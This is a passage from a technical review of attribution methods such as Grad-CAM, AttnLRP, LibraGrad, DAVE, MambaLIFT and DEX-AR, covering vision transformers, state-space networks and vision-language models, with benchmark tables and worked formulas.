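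AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention, for which it needs two additional rules. Where attention weights multiply the patches' vectors, each of the two factors receives half the relevance. At the softmax, let $z_j$ be the number that produces attention weight $A_j$, and $R_j$ the relevance that this weight received. The rule that Nishankar and colleagues give then simplifies to

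$$R(z_j) = z_j\Big(R_j - A_j \sum_k R_k\Big).$$

Suppose two patches each have $z = 1$, so both attention weights are 0.5, and the weights received relevances of 3 and 1. The rule gives 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 for the first patch and 1 × (1 − 2) = −1 for the second. The first patch gets positive relevance because its attention weight received more than its proportional share of 2. The total falls from 4 to 0 because the rule approximates the softmax by a linear function, whose constant term absorbs the other 4.

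| Method | What the network must have |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Differentiable operations |
| Class activation map | Global average pooling and one linear classifier |
| Grad-CAM | A layer that forms a spatial map |
| Guided Grad-CAM | A spatial map and ReLUs |
| Attention rollout | A class token and attention between all tokens |
| AttnLRP | A type of attention for which someone has worked out the rules |

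### Finding a feature map in a transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature map, so applying Grad-CAM to it requires a substitute. A 224×224-pixel image split into 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 patch vectors, and the model adds a class token. Researchers usually drop the class token, arrange the patch vectors in a 14×14 grid and treat each vector dimension as a channel.

They also have to choose where in the network to take these vectors from. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six candidates within a single block, including the attention weights and the block's final output. These candidates hold different information, since an attention matrix records how strongly patches draw on each other, while a patch vector records what the network has computed for that patch. Wall, Wang and colleagues also audited 175 papers that used Grad-CAM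 or a related method on transformers, and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method.

Applying Grad-CAM to the patch vectors after the last block of a standard ViT may seem natural, but it returns an empty map. The classifier reads only the class token at that point, so the patch vectors have no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. The popular pytorch-grad-cam library therefore uses the normalised vectors that enter the last block, which can still affect the class token through attention. These vectors contain information about relationships between patches because attention in earlier blocks has already mixed them. Wall and colleagues object that vectors taken before a block's attention lack this information, but that is true only in the first block.

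Such details can make a large difference. For example, Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM's map for ViT-B/16 changed when they altered the image slightly. The average was 1.94 with pytorch-grad-cam and 0.27 with their own short implementation, although they describe the same target layer in both cases. The second figure comes from only 100 images, but they attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer.

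### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The broadest comparison of attribution methods across recent architectures is the main experiment in a preprint by Nishankar and colleagues. They ran 13 methods on eight ImageNet networks, using 1,000 validation photographs with outlines of the objects. Guided backpropagation is not among the 13, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about it. They ran attention rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16. The AttnLRP software could have produced maps for the other transformers by falling back on generic rules, but they left these out because they would not have been true AttnLRP maps.

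In their first test, a map scores a hit when its brightest pixel lies inside the box around the object. Picking a pixel at random gives a hit rate of 0.61. The table gives the hit rates for five of the methods.

| Network | How positions exchange information | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
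| ViT-B/16 | Attention over the whole image | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced map | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
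| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The plain gradient falls from 0.82 on ResNet-50 to 0.65 on ViT-B/16, close to the random level. Grad-CAM stays high on most of the transformers but drops to 0.55, below the random level, on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, where a formula that takes less computation replaces the softmax. AttnLRP scores 0.83 on ViT-B/16, above the plain gradient but slightly below SmoothGrad (0.85) and well below Grad-CAM.

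Nishankar and colleagues measured how well a ranking of methods transfers between networks by correlating the rankings for every pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and randomly shuffled ones give about 0. This figure probably understates how well rankings transfer. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so their order depends on small differences and could easily change on another network even if the methods worked just as well there.

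Some of the box scores may also come from fewer than 1,000 images. For the last five networks in the table, 53 of the 55 published scores are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.90. With 1,000 images, about half the scores should be odd hundredths, but with 50 images every score would be a multiple of 0.02. If these scores come from only 50 images, differences below about 0.1 could be due to chance.

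### Boxes and outlines

The box test is too easy. The objects' boxes cover 59% of the image on average and usually include the centre, so a map that always peaks in the middle would score well, and even a perfect score wouldn't be evidence that the map follows the object.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the fraction of a map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average, so a uniform map scores 0.18. They scored six gradient and CAM methods this way, and the table shows four of them.

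| Network | Plain gradient | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

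No method scores above 0.60 on this test. Grad-CAM has a perfect box score on Swin-B but scores only 0.51 here, so almost half of the map's brightness lies outside the object. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, including a tie on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues therefore conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance came largely from the box test. But Grad-CAM still leads clearly on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. It fails on EfficientViT-B2 in both tests.

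The outline score somewhat disadvantages Grad-CAM, because a map with 32-pixel cells can't follow a narrow leg or tail. Both scores also assume that the network used the object. BagNet recognised the tench partly from the fingers of the person holding it, and a faithful map would lose points for highlighting them. The researchers also took the absolute value of every map before scoring, so evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it.

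The faithfulness tests barely distinguished the methods. One test hid random groups of pixels and correlated their total attribution with the change in the class score. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, far smaller than the variation between photographs, and a statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed. Another measure of faithfulness was inconclusive after correction for multiple tests. The benchmark therefore helps identify which maps locate objects, but not which maps show what the networks used.

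Attention rollout's map changed least when the researchers altered the image slightly, but the map was already nearly uniform. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was much less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, with an average sensitivity of 17.18 compared with 0.19.

Methods that only alter the input, such as moving a square across it to cover one part at a time, run on any of these architectures. On ViT-B/16, this method scored 0.76 in the box test but took 11 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 seconds for most gradient and CAM methods.

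### Why some maps fail

The researchers attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to flat feature maps. These networks have a 7×7 map, but linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, which could make the positions more alike. Relative to the mean, activation strength varied about half as much across positions in EfficientViT as in Swin-B (0.29 and 0.56), although the researchers measured this on only 20 images. Access to the whole image can't be the full explanation, because every position in ViT-B/16 also has it and Grad-CAM works fairly well on that network. Both linear-attention networks also belong to the same family, so another feature of their design could be responsible.

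For Grad-CAM++, the proposed cause is a division by numbers close to zero. Instead of one average weight per channel, this method weights each position by

$$\frac{D_2}{2D_2 + D_3 \sum_q a_k(q)},$$

where $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to the activation at that position. If $D_2 = 1$ and the second term in the denominator is −1.99, the weight is 100. If that term changes slightly to −2.01, the weight becomes −100. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole image makes such near-cancellations likely, while attention within small windows does not.

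A further test on 100 images fits this pattern. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the same median sensitivity, 0.18. On ViT-B/16, the median for Grad-CAM++ was 2.0, but a few extreme images raised the mean to 18.1. On MaxViT-S, which also mixes distant positions, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images. However, the researchers didn't measure the denominators, and their explanation of why the method works on ResNet-50 is incomplete. They say the score there is linear in the feature maps, but a linear score has second and third derivatives of zero, which would leave the weight undefined. Grad-CAM++ normally avoids this by using the exponential of the score.

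VarGrad was extremely unstable on Swin-B, with an average sensitivity of 73.5, compared with 0.86 on PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues note that a handful of images dominate the Swin-B average. Swin computes attention within separate windows of the image, and they hypothesise that noise may push information across the window boundaries and cause sudden jumps in the gradient. A difficulty with this hypothesis is that noise changes the pixels' values but does not move any patch into another window.

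The edges of the square blocks in Grad-CAM's maps line up with the cells of the enlarged 7×7 grid. Window boundaries don't explain the blocks, because PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S show the same blocks without Swin's shifted windows.

The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size could account for some of the differences between architectures. The researchers used one random seed and did not search for the best layer for Grad-CAM. The result therefore shows only that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT at the usual layer, and another layer might work better.

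### Gradients through normalisation, gates and attention

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, give a more general reason why gradient-based attributions work less well on transformers. Many methods multiply each input by its gradient to estimate its contribution. In a network with only ReLUs, convolutions and pooling, these products account for the whole output once the biases $b_j$ are included:

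$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

For $f = \max(0, 2x + 1)$ at $x = 3$, the output is 7, of which the input contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and the bias 1. Skip connections and batch normalisation preserve this split between input and bias contributions, so it also holds for a ResNet.

When a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the input times the gradient no longer equals the output. If $f = x \cdot x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9, but the input times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. Attention multiplies patch vectors by weights that depend on the patches, and a GELU or SiLU multiplies its input by a gate that depends on the same input.

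Layer normalisation, which rescales each patch vector to a standard size, has the opposite effect. Doubling the vector leaves the output practically unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of the vector is zero. The contributions of the vector's numbers therefore add up to zero, however large the output is.

LibraGrad leaves the network's output unchanged but treats the attention weights, the gates and the normalisation's divisor as constants in the backward pass. In the example, holding one factor of $x \cdot x$ constant at 3 gives a gradient of 3 and a contribution of 9, which equals the output. For a SiLU, the backward pass multiplies the signal by $\sigma(z)$ instead of the true derivative. Since $\sigma(z)$ is always positive, this also removes the sign reversals that make guided backpropagation ambiguous on such networks.

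Mehri and colleagues tested the change on a ViT-B with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They hid the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Higher scores mean a faster fall. "GradCAM+" is their name for a variant of Grad-CAM that combines several layers.

| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | – |
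| AttnLRP | 38.5 | – |
| Input times gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| GradCAM+ | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| FullGrad+ (adds up contributions from all layers and biases) | 44.2 | 63.1 |

On a set of medical X-rays, the score for input times gradient fell from 25.5 to 21.6, although the improvement is described as universal. Accounting for the whole output isn't enough on its own. Integrated gradients always accounts for the change in output from the baseline, yet it did hardly better than input times gradient.

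DAVE, a method from Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, starts from the same split. They write each layer of a transformer as an input-dependent linear map plus a constant, $F(x) = L(x)\,x + b$. For a single number, the derivative is

$$F'(x) = L(x) + L'(x)\,x.$$

DAVE keeps $L(x)$, which describes what the layer did to this input, and discards the second term, which describes how $L$ would change if the input changed. Multiplying the retained parts of all layers gives one weight $W(x)$ for each pixel. To remove grid patterns caused by the patches, DAVE then averages these weights over small rotations and shifts $\tau$ and over random noise $\epsilon$:

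$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(x + \epsilon))\big)\Big] \odot x.$$

In one comparison, when a photograph was rotated by 5 degrees and shifted by up to 20 pixels, DAVE continued to highlight the same features, while AttnLRP did not. But DAVE averages over such changes, so some of its stability comes from how it is built and doesn't show that the highlighted pixels mattered more to the network.

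Holding attention constant also omits part of the decision. If a network recognises a dog mainly by directing attention to its head, DAVE and LibraGrad leave out how the network selected the head. AttnLRP is designed to include this step by passing relevance back through the softmax. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the localisation score on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when the method used the full gradient through attention instead of holding the attention weights constant. This is some evidence for constant weights when locating objects, but the comparison used settings chosen for good localisation, and a map can locate an object better while explaining less of the decision.

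### Networks without attention

State-space networks need rules of their own. VMamba, an image network of this type, reads the positions of an image as a sequence, in four different directions, and carries information along in a memory $h$. At step $t$, with input $u_t$, the memory becomes

$$h_t = \bar A_t\, h_{t-1} + \tau_t B_t u_t.$$

The first term determines how much of the old memory remains, and the second adds new information. The step size $\tau_t$ and the matrices $\bar A_t$ and $B_t$ all depend on the input, so what the network keeps in memory can vary with the input. One can still compute a gradient, but AttnLRP's softmax rules don't apply because the update has no softmax.

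An earlier method, MambaLRP, treats $\tau_t$ and $B_t$ as constants, much as LibraGrad treats attention weights. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) instead gives $\tau_t$ and $B_t$ a share of the attribution. It explains the difference between the class scores of a photograph and a reference image, averaged over four random-noise references.

For a product $y = ab$ whose factors change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ from their reference values $a_0$ and $b_0$, the contributions are

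$$R_a = b_0\,\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a_0\,\Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

If $a$ rises from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 2 to 5, the product rises by 13, from 2 to 15. The method attributes 4 + 3 = 7 of this rise to $a$ and 3 + 3 = 6 to $b$. For $\tau_t B_t u_t$, which has three factors, the method divides each interaction equally among the factors involved.

Kakati and Puhan tested the maps by replacing pixels in order of importance. With the average colour as the replacement, MambaLIFT did significantly better than MambaLRP on two sizes of VMamba. With a blurred version of the image, MambaLIFT was equivalent on the larger network and no worse on the smaller one, so its advantage depends on the test. They also point out that contributions can add up exactly to the change in the score without predicting the effect of altering one part of the network. Their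 preprint has not been peer reviewed.

### Positive gradients in vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about images. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into tokens, and a language model generates the answer one text token at a time. The model may generate the word "dog" because of the image or because that word often follows the previous words, so an attribution method has to separate the two influences.

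Raw attention is a poor guide to which parts of an image a vision-language model uses. Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract attention regardless of the question. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) reports that raw attention hit the relevant object for only 9.7% of questions, compared with 19.3% for a randomly chosen token.

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, use gradients with respect to the attention weights instead. Let $g_i(v)$ be the derivative of the next token's score with respect to the weight that head $i$ gives to token $v$. The map's value at image token $v$ is

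$$E(v) = \sum_i \omega_i \max\big(0,\, g_i(v)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{\text{image}} g_i - \max_{\text{text}} g_i\Big),$$

where the sum covers the heads in all layers. If a head's largest derivative is 0.5 for an image token and 0.2 for a text token, the head counts with a weight of 0.3. With the two values reversed, it doesn't count at all.

Keeping only positive derivatives resembles the backward ReLU in guided backpropagation, but DEX-AR applies the rule to the attention gradients themselves, not at every ReLU on the way down. Bousselham and colleagues tested its effect on photographs with outlined objects, measuring the overlap (IoU) between the objects and the brightest part of the map:

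| Model | All layers: all gradients | All layers: positive only | Last layer: all gradients | Last layer: positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31.56 | 36.34 | 24.54 | 33.05 |
| BakLLaVA | 35.09 | 35.85 | 27.80 | 32.87 |
| PaliGemma | 22.90 | 23.55 | 22.83 | 22.85 |
| Florence-2 | 30.44 | 32.48 | 27.01 | 26.91 |

With all layers, the rule improved overlap in all four models, but the improvement was substantial only in LLaVA. With the last layer alone, it made almost no difference for PaliGemma and slightly lowered the score for Florence-2. The absolute scores are somewhat inflated because, for each map, the researchers chose the brightness threshold that gave the best overlap with the true outlines.

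Other methods for transformers also discard negative gradients. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) suggests that this practice may have spread partly because using all gradients, or their absolute values, gave poor results in experiments. But without negative gradients, the map omits evidence against the chosen word.

Better overlap also doesn't show that a map is specific to a word. Bousselham and colleagues had each model classify an image, then compared the map with the outlines of all the labelled objects in that image. A map that highlighted every prominent object, whatever class the model predicted, would score well.
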